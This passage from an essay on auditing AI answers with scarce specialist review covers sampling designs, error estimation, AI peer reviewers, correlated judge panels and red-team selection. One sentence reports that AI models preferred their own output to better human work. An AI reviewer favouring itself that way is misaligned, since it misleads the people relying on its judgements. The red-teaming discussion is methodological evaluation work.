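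When d is at least as large as V, the best share is 100%, so the cheap ratings aren't worth buying. This always happens with a rater who flags nothing, because d then equals p, which is larger than p(1 − p). For a stratum where all the errors are specialist-only, the cheapest design is therefore to skip the cheap rater and pay specialists.

The chance of expert review can also vary from answer to answer, which statisticians call *active sampling*. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this chance should be proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error on the answer, capped at 100%. If the rater has a 16% chance of being wrong about one answer and a 1% chance of being wrong about another, the first should be four times as likely to go to an expert.

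In their best-known test, they estimated how often GPT-4 answers people's questions better than Claude 2.1 does. Active sampling reached the target precision at about 40% of the cost of using the expensive rater alone. But the expensive rater was an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to predict its ratings. Human specialists may be much harder to predict, so the saving may be smaller with them.

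On a set of question-answering results with human labels, active sampling did little better than sending experts a fixed random share. A version given the cheap rater's true errors often did much better than either. So the theory is sound, but the rater's own uncertainty poorly predicted its errors.

### Gains from sampling and gains from estimation

Cheap ratings can help an auditor choose which answers experts read and turn the experts' verdicts into an estimate. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the gain from each use separately. They used three sets of human preferences between AI responses, and the answers of 19 question-answering systems to the same 1,000 questions. Every item already had a human label, so they could hide the labels, reveal only the ones a method selected, and compare its estimate with the truth. In the main tests,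 each method was limited to labels for a quarter of the items.

The reference method sorts the answers by cheap score into ten bins, has humans label the same fraction of each bin, and averages their verdicts, weighting each bin by its size. It applies no correction. Without the bins, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference sets, and almost three times as high for one of the question-answering systems. With the bins, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%, because the bins had already used most of the information in the scores.

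The 10,000 answers in the example show why. The table compares several ways of spending 700 specialist readings.

| How the specialists' readings are used | Standard error of the estimated number of errors |
|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring cheap ratings | 74 |
| All 300 flagged answers and 400 unflagged ones | 66 |
| Random sample with the full correction (λ = 1) | 58 |
| Random sample with the tuned correction (λ = 0.78) | 56 |
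| Same fraction of each pile (21 flagged, 679 unflagged) | 56 |
| Neyman allocation (57 flagged, 643 unflagged) | 54 |

Sampling the same fraction of the flagged and unflagged piles does as well as the tuned correction, and the auditor only has to compute a weighted average. Checking every flagged item is a fairly inefficient way to estimate the error rate, because it leaves fewer expert readings for the unflagged pile, where most of the uncertainty is. It may still be worthwhile for a developer who wants to correct the errors.

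Liu and colleagues tested a version of active sampling that mixes in some uniform sampling for safety. It beat an otherwise identical method with uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat the simple bins for only four. It keeps to its budget only on average, and exceeded it in about 48% of runs.

A more accurate estimate for each system doesn't guarantee a better choice between systems. Allocating labels by the judge's confidence lowered the estimation error for 13 of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system in 97.2% of runs, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation.

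Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling from five to ten bins, or fewer when the budget is small, and adding a correction or unequal allocation only if earlier labels show that it helps. For rare errors I would lean towards fewer bins, because finding no errors in a handful of labels gives little information about a bin's error rate.

### When the cheap rater is confidently wrong

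An AI judge that lacks the knowledge to recognise an error usually passes the answer with high confidence. If specialists review the answers the judge is least certain about, they will tend to miss these errors.

Liu and colleagues found a mild case of this. For one question-answering system, the judge gave the answers in the top bin nearly perfect scores, although people had approved only 77% of them. Allocating labels by the judge's confidence cut that bin's share from 25 labels to 5, and the mean squared error of the overall estimate rose by 71.7%. Making the judges' stated probabilities more extreme, as an overconfident judge's would be, increased the error in 26 of 27 tests.

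Active sampling stays unbiased by giving more weight to answers that were unlikely to reach an expert. An answer that an expert reads contributes

**cheap rating + (expert verdict − cheap rating) / chance of expert review**

and an answer that no expert reads contributes its cheap rating alone. If an answer had a 5% chance of review and a specialist finds an error that the judge missed, that error counts as 20. It stands for itself and for 19 others that probably went unread.

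This works only if every answer has a known chance of review above zero, and it works badly if that chance is small. Suppose the judge has confidently passed 100 answers containing errors that only specialists can detect. The table shows what happens at different chances of review.

| Chance that a specialist reads each one | Chance of finding none of the 100 | Weight of each error found | Standard error from these answers |
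|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 20 | 44 |
| 1% | 37% | 100 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1,000 | 316 |
| 0 | 100% | (none found) | no valid estimate |

If each of these errors had a 0.1% chance of being sampled, nine audits in ten would estimate that there were none, and the tenth would estimate 1,000 or more. The average over many audits would be 100, the true number, but no single audit would give a useful estimate. The nine that found nothing would also look precise, because the specialists agreed with the judge about every confident answer they read. If the chance were zero, the estimate would leave these errors out, so the software library that Merad and colleagues describe requires every uncertainty score to be above zero.

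Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, propose mixing the two kinds of sampling. In the simplest version, an answer's chance of review is

**(1 − m) × uncertainty-based chance + m × uniform chance**

where m is between 0 and 1. With 700 readings for 10,000 answers, the uniform chance is 7%. If m is 0.5, no answer has less than a 3.5% chance of review, however confident the judge is. The specialists would then have about a 3% chance of missing all 100 hidden errors, and the standard error from them would be about 53. In general, the variance of the correction can be at most about 1/m times what uniform sampling would give.

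Li and colleagues choose m by estimating where the cheap rater goes wrong, then allow for mistakes in that estimate. They tested this on survey data about approval of a presidential candidate, using a prediction model deliberately trained on little data. Sampling by the model's uncertainty gave less precise estimates than uniform sampling, and mixing the two gave more precise estimates than either. In an audit for errors that only specialists can detect, though, specialists must supply the data for choosing m, as they do for a pilot, because generalists' verdicts would make m too low.

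An answer's real chance of expert review can also differ from the chance the auditor recorded. If a specialist returns the hardest answers unread, those answers have no real chance of review. Merad and colleagues think the assumption that fails most often in practice is that the labelled answers come from the same source as the rest. They think it typically fails because experts labelled those answers earlier. For example, expert verdicts on last year's model can't correct a judge's ratings of this year's model.

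Confidence intervals also need checking. When Liu and colleagues used a pilot to allocate the remaining labels, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. This was partly due to bias from reusing the pilot labels, but coverage was still only 85% to 93% with unbiased estimates of the rate and its variance. The variance estimate was right on average, but it was usually too low and occasionally much too high, so most of the intervals were too narrow. Rare errors with large weights would probably make this pattern stronger.

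### Questions that no single specialist can answer

Some questions span so many fields that no one person can tell whether an answer is right. A cardiologist may not know what is causing a patient's breathlessness but still be sure it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy mainly from such rejections.

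The method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options, where each option falls in a different specialist's field. The evaluator sends each question to one of the K specialists at random and asks only whether the correct answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" identifies the correct option, which gives a full label, while a "no" rules out one option. Let q̂ be the share of "no" questions on which the model did not choose the ruled-out option.

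A model with accuracy A avoids the ruled-out option whenever it is right. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and random routing makes each of these equally likely to be the one ruled out. So it avoids the ruled-out option with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), and

**q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1)**

Solving for A gives the estimate:

**Â = (K − 1)q̂ − (K − 2)**

With K = 4 and q̂ = 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

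A rejection carries less information than a full label. With K options and a model accuracy of A, it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A rejections to match the precision of one full label, which is about 3.9 at K = 4 and A = 0.7. If 400 questions go out, about 100 should come back with a "yes" and 300 with a "no", and together these give about the same precision as 178 full labels. The number of rejections needed rises sharply with more options and a weaker model. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it takes 71 rejections to match one full label.

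Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on several benchmarks, using small OpenAI models. The table compares 300 full labels with 300 rejections, except on GPQA, where it compares 120 of each. The ± figures are estimated standard deviations.

| Benchmark | Estimate from full labels | Estimate from rejections | Accuracy on the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE (medical licensing questions) | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 92.7% |
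| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 59.5% |

Rejections gave roughly correct estimates with wider margins of error, as the theory predicts. Combining them with full labels generally gave narrower margins than either alone. The method worked poorly for sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Even with 15 rejections for every full label, the accuracy estimate was 10.8% ± 16.5 from the rejections and 19.4% ± 7.1 from the full labels. With 16 options, the estimate from rejections is negative whenever q̂ is below 93.3%.

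The team also used rejections to guide an automated search for better AI workflows. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. But for each search method, the team tried two ways of scoring and reported whichever did better, which favours the automated systems.

In all of these experiments, a program generated the rejections from answer keys. The experiments confirm the algebra, but no cardiologist had to decide whether a case was outside cardiology, so the assumptions about people are untested.

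*Multiple choice* is the most restrictive assumption. It suits a diagnosis or the search for a software fault, where each engineer can rule out one component, but not a page of advice on rotor noise, which has no fixed list of alternatives. The method also checks only which option the model chose, so a model that correctly chose "heart disease" and then recommended a dangerous dose would still count as right.

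Random routing goes against normal practice, since a hospital sends a patient to the specialist who seems most likely to help. That specialist's field is often also the most plausible wrong option. Suppose the model's accuracy is 70% and K is 4. Under random routing, the ruled-out option matches the model's choice in a third of the model's errors. If normal routing raises that share to 60%, q̂ falls from 0.9 to 0.82, and the estimated accuracy falls from 70% to 46%.

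An evaluator who is testing only one model can do better than random routing by sending each question to the specialist in the field that the model chose. If that specialist can reliably say "yes" or "no", as the method assumes, each reply shows whether the model was right and so counts as a full label. Random routing makes more sense when the evaluator wants to reuse the labels for other models, whose choices are not yet known.

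The rejections must also be reliable. If specialists wrongly reject 10% of the cases that belong to their field, the estimate in the four-option example falls from 70% to about 64%, because some of the model's correct choices then appear to have been ruled out. Overlapping fields cause a similar problem, since a patient's breathlessness can come from both the heart and the lungs. Yin and colleagues acknowledge biased answers, uncertain answers and overlapping fields, and point to related methods that allow for some of these problems. Those methods require an estimate of how often specialists make mistakes, which an evaluator could measure by mixing in cases with known answers.

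## What AI reviewers find and miss

An AI judge can serve as a cheap rater whose mistakes specialists correct. If it caught most of the errors that only specialists can detect, specialists would only need to check the errors it flagged. AI reviewers' best results are very good, but they mostly involve errors that a well-read generalist could also find.

### Planted errors

In a preprint posted on medRxiv in October 2026, Rust and colleagues gave 15 AI models the clinical papers with planted errors that Schroter and colleagues had sent to human reviewers. The models found 53% to 96% of the errors, while the human reviewers had found about 27%, according to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest. The models' average time per paper ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

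Those papers are old enough that they, and the list of their errors, might have been in the models' training data. The team therefore added randomised trials published in 2026 that contained the same 14 types of error (Гоменюк, 2026, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*). Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in the newer papers, so memory is unlikely to explain its success. The human figure comes from the older papers, so it is fairer to compare it with the model's 96% on those papers.

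Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who wrote them. Deciding whether a review mentions a listed error is fairly easy, so using AI graders is probably a minor weakness. But with such a key, a reviewer can score better by listing every flaw a trial could have. The human reviewers also didn't know that the papers contained planted errors.

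What AI reviewers find depends on the kind of error. Biased randomisation is a standard topic in textbooks on clinical trials, and large models have been trained on many of them. It is now hard to justify paying a person only to run through a methods checklist. But AI reviewers' success with textbook errors is much weaker evidence that they can find errors that depend on the working habits of one subfield.

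AI reviewers catch fewer errors when the errors are subtler. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models found a first set too easily, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting text. Litvak removed a statistical step that one paper's meta-analysis required, and removed the sentence in another paper that explained how its main measure was calculated. Of 11 systems, the best (GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort) caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All 11 missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. A deletion leaves no false statement on the page, so a reviewer has to know what that kind of paper should contain to notice it.

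Older models did far worse. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, on papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, into which 145 errors had been inserted. The models caught 12% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review and 22% when given a one-sentence instruction to verify the content. These rates and the 71% for the AI judge in Cecil and Freedman's medical study vary too much for an auditor to adopt any one of them as a general estimate of sensitivity.

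### Criticisms of real papers

Real papers have no answer key, so people who know the subject must judge each criticism. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists, each working within their own subfield, spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI models, which could also open the supplementary files, run the code and search the web. The scientists rated each criticism for correctness, rated the correct ones for significance (from 0 to 2), and then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

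| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer but raised more important points. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people made about nine on average. The study describes this limit as a handicap for the models, but it may have helped them, because a person's five best points would probably also score higher on average than all nine.

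About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in any human review (95% interval 16% to 35%). The scientists judged 82% of these unmatched criticisms correct, compared with 84% of the rest, though they rated fewer of them highly significant. Some of the unmatched criticisms came from reading code. In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared a formula with the authors' code and found that a reader couldn't tell which of two versions they had run. The scientist who rated this point was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly, because it takes so long. Specialists miss such problems because they don't check for them, and AI reviewers can do that checking with little effort.

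AI reviewers are weakest on the conventions of a subfield, the subject of 54 of the scientists' 260 comments on weaknesses. GPT-5.2 complained that a particle physics paper didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. That was true, but physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material within the collaboration, and nobody in the field expects a paper to include it. The AI's objection to mixed calibrations in astrophysics failed for a similar reason. In another 37 comments, scientists said a model had called something missing that was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air pollution study for not correcting a known bias, although the study described the correction and gave its equation.

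These comments are about false alarms. A model that doesn't know a convention would presumably also miss violations of it, but the scientists were rating criticisms, so their ratings don't cover missed errors. A comparison of reviews gives some idea of the misses. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points in a human review, and a second human reviewer raised about 26%.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report a much larger advantage for AI. They collected 134 reviews of 124 papers, written by well-paid academics for a Harvard service that gives scholars comments on their drafts. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the reviews. The AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect of the paper, and contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Dolan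 (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors also preferred the AI's reviews in most cases when they compared a sample without knowing which reviews were human.

The newer model may explain some of the difference between the two studies, but their methods for identifying incorrect claims also matter. King and Worthington checked each claim against the manuscript. The complaint about the particle physics paper would pass that check because the manuscript did lack the details, and only someone who knew the field's conventions would reject it. Editors of general journals also read far outside their subfields, so their preference is good evidence that a review is thorough and useful, but weaker evidence that it catches errors only specialists can detect.

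### Why a panel of AI reviewers is worth less than its size

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that AI reviewers tend to make the same points. The study paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another. When both reviewers were AI models, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% when both were people. An auditor therefore can't assume that ten AI reviewers will catch the errors that one misses.

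Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews. If two human reviews made the same 8.8 separate points, each point would match only one of the 8.8 in the other review, so only 11% of pairs of points would agree. Two identical AI reviews with the average 4.2 points would reach 24%. Even so, human reviewers reached less than a third of their maximum, while the AI models reached almost 90% of theirs.

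The study also measured how many of the human reviewers' points the models raised, and this gives a more moderate result. One model raised 26.9% of them on average. If models found points independently, and all points were equally easy to find, three models would raise

**1 − (1 − 0.269)³ = 61%**

and two would raise 47%. The three models together actually raised 46.3%, so by this measure three AI reviewers were worth about two.

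Votes can overlap even more. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that amounted to about two independent votes. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, this implies a correlation ρ of about 0.44. At that correlation, adding more judges could never make the panel worth more than 1/0.44, or about 2.3, independent votes.

This matters most when every judge passes an answer. Suppose each judge passes 30% of wrong answers. Nine independent judges would all pass a wrong answer 0.002% of the time (0.3⁹), while two would do so 9% of the time (0.3²). An auditor who treated the nine judges as independent would be far too confident in a unanimous pass.

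A panel of AI reviewers, like a panel of human ones, is more useful when a single flag is enough to send an item to a specialist. Pooling all 11 systems in Litvak's test raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93 out of 100. If the systems had missed errors independently of one another, they would almost certainly have caught all 100. Rerunning the same model found nothing new. Refine.ink, a commercial tool that ranked only sixth on its own, added the most to the best model's catches, so the choice of a second reviewer should depend on how it differs from the first as well as on its score.

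Pooling the systems' comments also creates more to check. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, including 512 from GPT-5.5 alone. Many were presumably repeats, and Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms.

### Searching mathematics papers for errors

Mathematics suits AI reviewers because some of their findings are easy to confirm. If a theorem is supposed to hold for every number and a model finds one for which it fails, a reader can check that one case. In a study for MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics, GPT-6.1 Sol looked for such counterexamples to the main theorems of recent papers. The team then had each counterexample verified and graded by severity. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by a team member, gives the results.

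| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Edge: clear intent, but a gap in the literal wording | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |

The drop in major errors is probably real, although 1.5% of 137 is only two papers. At the earlier rate, the expected number would be about eight, with about a 1% chance of two or fewer. The post suggests that authors had begun to check their drafts with AI before posting them. It also mentions the possibility that models have more trouble finding errors in arguments that AI helped to write, in which case fewer errors would be caught even if just as many were made. The counterexample search can't show which explanation is right, but specialists could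 find out by reading a random sample of the papers that passed.

A search for counterexamples also misses faulty proofs of true theorems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested models on proofs from mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a flawed result. Even with eight attempts per paper, two AI checkers missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also flagged several other problems per paper. Some of those may be real errors the authors never noticed, so the checkers' precision is uncertain.

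One AI reviewer can find serious errors that others miss. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a checker called OSVerify that found significant mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed in each of 11 mathematics papers. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions survived revision. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes another proof, which GPT-6 Pro drafted and then repaired after OSVerify found a major error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. These examples were chosen because OSVerify succeeded, so we can't infer much from them about how many errors it misses. But they do show that three clean reviews from closely related systems can be very weak evidence that a proof is correct.

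### When experts grade the work by hand

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to which model would make the better reviewer. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published hand grades for six models on tasks from its own work. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in a reviewer.

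Models do worst at judging which of two pieces of work is better. *TASTE*, a test that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, consists of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, and the task is to pick the stronger one in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 70%. In a rerun in November, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it. Experts disagree about such proposals too, so a model that disagrees with a label isn't always wrong. Still, the contrast with the 99% on clinical trials suggests that models are much better at finding a known type of flaw than at weighing the merits of a research idea.

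### Non-specialists with an AI assistant

A cheaper plan is to give generalists an AI assistant and hope that the pair can do a specialist's job. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people without specialist knowledge answer hard questions while talking to a language model. These pairs did better than the people or the model alone.

That can happen without anyone catching any of the model's mistakes. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and accepts the model's answer on the rest, where it is right 70% of the time. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 2022 data in *Confirmation bias* and found signs of this strategy. On the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person does.

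Recchia and colleagues then tested people on subjects they knew little about. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5, which answered exactly three of the four correctly. The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from the model.

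The published counts show why. The model was wrong on one question per participant, or 192 in all, and participants got 72 of those right. Their sensitivity was therefore about 38%. To reach 71% overall, they must have accepted about 82% of the model's correct answers and rejected the other 18%. Their accuracy was

**0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.38 ≈ 0.71**

Overruling a model on a two-option question raises accuracy only if the errors caught outnumber the correct answers rejected:

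**p·s > (1 − p)(1 − specificity)**

When the model is wrong 25% of the time, a reviewer must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one for most rejections to be correct. These participants were only about twice as likely. If the model were wrong 2% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 49. As models improve, letting a generalist overrule them becomes more dangerous, and sending the generalist's objections to a specialist makes more sense.

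Even the 38% overstates the participants' ability. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, or 21% of the 192, the participant succeeded by finding contradictions or combining information from different questions. Participants would find no contradictions if the model's false belief were consistent.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but the overall difference (73% compared with 69%) wasn't significant.

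In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. For each question, they all saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to research, written by the same model. Experts had confirmed that whenever the model's answer was wrong, at least one of these points was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The list brought no overall gain, as people with it scored 73% and people without it scored 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

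Participants had recorded an opinion before they saw the model's answer, but they still deferred to it. Recording an opinion first might work better for specialists, who have more knowledge to check a fluent answer against. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone, but did better than either when the people were better than the AI. Newer models than those in the 2025 experiments would be right more often, which would give generalists even less to add.

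Separate readings avoid some of this deference. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an AI agent and human checkers agreed on 86%. A third check settled the other 48 or so and found that both had made mistakes. Checking that small a number is a good use of a specialist's time. As in two-phase sampling, the specialist should also read a random sample of the claims on which the agent and the checkers agreed.

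### What formal proof checking leaves to the specialist

In mathematics, software can completely take over one part of the specialist's job, which is checking a proof for gaps in its reasoning. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules, however long the proof is or whoever wrote it.

Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether the statement matches what the mathematician meant. If a theorem's conditions contradict each other, as when it covers only numbers that are both below 2 and above 3, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Conventions can also change the meaning. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, so a theorem about the average of a list treats the average of an empty list as zero, whether or not its author intended that.

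Such gaps between wording and intent are common. In 28% of the earlier papers, the worst problem the MathArena search found was an "edge" problem, where the intended claim was clear but its literal wording was false. Anyone translating one of these theorems into Lean has to choose the correction that matches the author's intent. The choice is often obvious, but in a specialised area it may require someone who knows how the result will be used. Every definition the statement relies on needs the same judgment, because a subtle mistake in a definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one.

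The work is much smaller than checking a proof, and people can do it in advance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems and required AI systems to prove or disprove them in Lean. A mathematician had to select the problems, but none has to read the systems' attempts to find out whether a proof is valid. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the five systems they tested, solving two problems (3%).

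Most mathematical writing isn't in a form that Lean can check. *K2-Horizon* (2026) points out that Lean can verify a result only after someone has formalised it, and that much of a paper, especially in applied mathematics, is ordinary prose that explains and motivates the results. Lean might verify a theorem about an acoustic equation in a paper on rotor noise, but an acoustician would still have to decide whether the equation describes the noise of a real rotor.

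## Choosing a red team and estimating what it missed

A red team is a group of people who deliberately search for a model's failures. Reviewers in a random audit read answers selected by chance, but red team members choose what to ask and can follow up on anything that looks weak. This helps them find rare failures that a random sample would probably miss. If a model confuses two similarly named drugs in one answer out of 100,000, a random sample of 300 answers has a 0.3% chance of including a case, while a pharmacist who knows that people mix up those names can ask about them in the first ten minutes.

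A red team's results don't show how often a failure happens. If 60 of a team's 300 conversations go wrong, the 20% rate depends on both the model and how well the team searched. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that error rates on its safety benchmarks, which OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly, "are not representative of average production traffic".

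Developers can use a red team first and then a random sample. The Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry body, published a case study on Microsoft's weekly red-team sprints. The failures found in the sprints became starting points for larger measurement datasets, but the sprints did not replace measurement at scale. In the drug example, auditors would draw a random sample of answers that mention either drug and have a pharmacist count the errors. As Kaur shows, a red team finding nothing means little unless the same team would probably have caught the fault in a model that had it.

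### A model of coverage

Let s_ij be the chance that team member i finds errors of type j during the exercise. If members miss errors independently, the whole team misses type j with probability

**M_j = ∏(1 − s_ij)**

where ∏ means multiplying over everyone on the team. If w_j is the severity weight of type j, the team can expect to miss a total severity of w_j·M_j, summed over all types.

Adding a person k multiplies M_j by (1 − s_kj), which lowers it by M_j·s_kj. The expected gain from that person is therefore

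**gain = sum of w_j·M_j·s_kj over all types j**

The rule is to add whoever has the largest gain, or the largest gain per dollar if people cost different amounts.

The table applies this rule to an invented team of four generalists. Each specialist has a 70% chance of finding the error in their own field and does as well as a generalist on everything else.

| Error type | Severity weight | Chance that one generalist finds it | Chance that all four miss it | Gain from a fifth generalist | Gain from a pharmacist | Gain from a probate lawyer |
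|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | 1 | 60% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Invented reference | 2 | 40% | 13% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wrong dose of a rare-disease drug | 10 | 2% | 92% | 0.18 | 6.46 | 0.18 |
| Outdated probate rule | 5 | 2% | 92% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Total | 18 | | | 0.40 | 6.67 | 3.53 |

The four generalists cover 3.9 of the 18 points of severity. A fifth generalist would add 0.4 points, while a pharmacist would add 6.7, about 17 times as much. Nearly half of the fifth generalist's gain comes from the 2% chance of noticing the wrong dose.

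The gains change as the team grows. After the pharmacist joins, a second pharmacist would add 2.1 and a probate lawyer 3.3, so the lawyer should come next even though a wrong dose has twice the weight. Choosing every member this way doesn't always produce the best team, but if everyone costs the same, it always achieves at least 63% of the best team's coverage.

As with panels of reviewers, assuming independence makes large teams look better than they are, and the sensitivities have to be estimated, for example from seeded errors. A more serious limitation is that the table contains only the error types someone thought to list. A missing type adds nothing to anyone's gain, so the rule never recommends anyone for being able to find it.

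### Two kinds of expertise

Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, compared three groups with different amounts of relevant knowledge. The 64 participants read a printed record of a customer trying to transfer $1,000 through a telephone banking system, and looked for design faults. The record contained 16 known problems. For example, the customer had to enter the amount in cents, and learned only at the end that the account did not allow transfers by phone.

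| Evaluators | Number | Average share found by one person | Share found by a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science students with no usability training | 31 | 22% | 51% (five people) |
| Usability specialists | 19 | 41% | 74% (three people), 87% (five) |
| Usability specialists who also knew telephone systems | 14 | 60% | 81% (two people), 90% (three) |

Five problems account for about two-thirds of the gap between the two groups of specialists, and all five mattered more on a telephone than on a screen. For instance, a phone menu should name each option before giving the number to press, because callers don't know whether they need a number until they have heard what it does. The system did the reverse, and the share of telephone specialists who noticed was 60 percentage points higher than the share of other usability specialists. Nielsen thinks putting the number first is probably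 better on a screen, so general training in usability could lead someone to approve the fault.

The students' results also show why adding more people of the same kind helps less and less. Five students found 51% of the 16 problems, and it took 14 to find just over 75%. If all the problems had been equally easy to find, five students would have found 71% and 14 would have found 97%. Students found some problems often and others hardly ever, so each new student mostly repeated what earlier ones had found.

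Nielsen's first list omitted six of the 16 problems, which the other evaluators found. Three of those six were among the five telephone problems. A red team graded only against its organiser's list of known faults could therefore get no credit for its most useful finds. The count of 16 also leaves out any problem that all 64 people missed.

The study may understate how much specialists matter for AI errors. More than half of the students found each of the three most serious problems, because a late or confusing error message is obvious to anyone who imagines making the call. An AI error can be serious without being obvious, such as a wrong dose in a fluent answer.

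Nielsen also compared evaluations of six systems and found that people reading a printed design had particular trouble noticing when something was missing. People using a working system did not, probably because they got stuck when they needed the missing part. This suggests having red-team members use the model for a real task from their own work, as well as read its answers.

### Asking questions and judging answers

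To find an error, a red-team member has to ask a question that produces it and then recognise it in the answer. Suppose a generalist has a 30% chance of asking a question that produces a wrong drug dose, and a 2% chance of noticing the error when it appears. The generalist's sensitivity is then 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.6%. If a pharmacist with a 70% chance of noticing the error reads the generalist's conversations, sensitivity rises to 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. A team that can afford only a few specialist hours may therefore do best to spend them on judging answers.

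In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a language model, trying to get it to break safety rules, and other participants judged each conversation. Medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and fact checkers judged those on matters of public interest. For hate speech or stereotypes about a demographic group, the judges usually belonged to that group, but some conversations also went to judges from outside it.

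Judges from the targeted group saw a broken rule in 45% of these conversations. The paper gives two overall figures for outsiders, 30% and 39%, but its outsider figures for hate speech and for stereotypes are both 41%, so the true gap is probably closer to 6 points than to 15. Most of the gap came from hate speech, which members of the group flagged in 50% of cases. The difference for stereotypes was not statistically significant.

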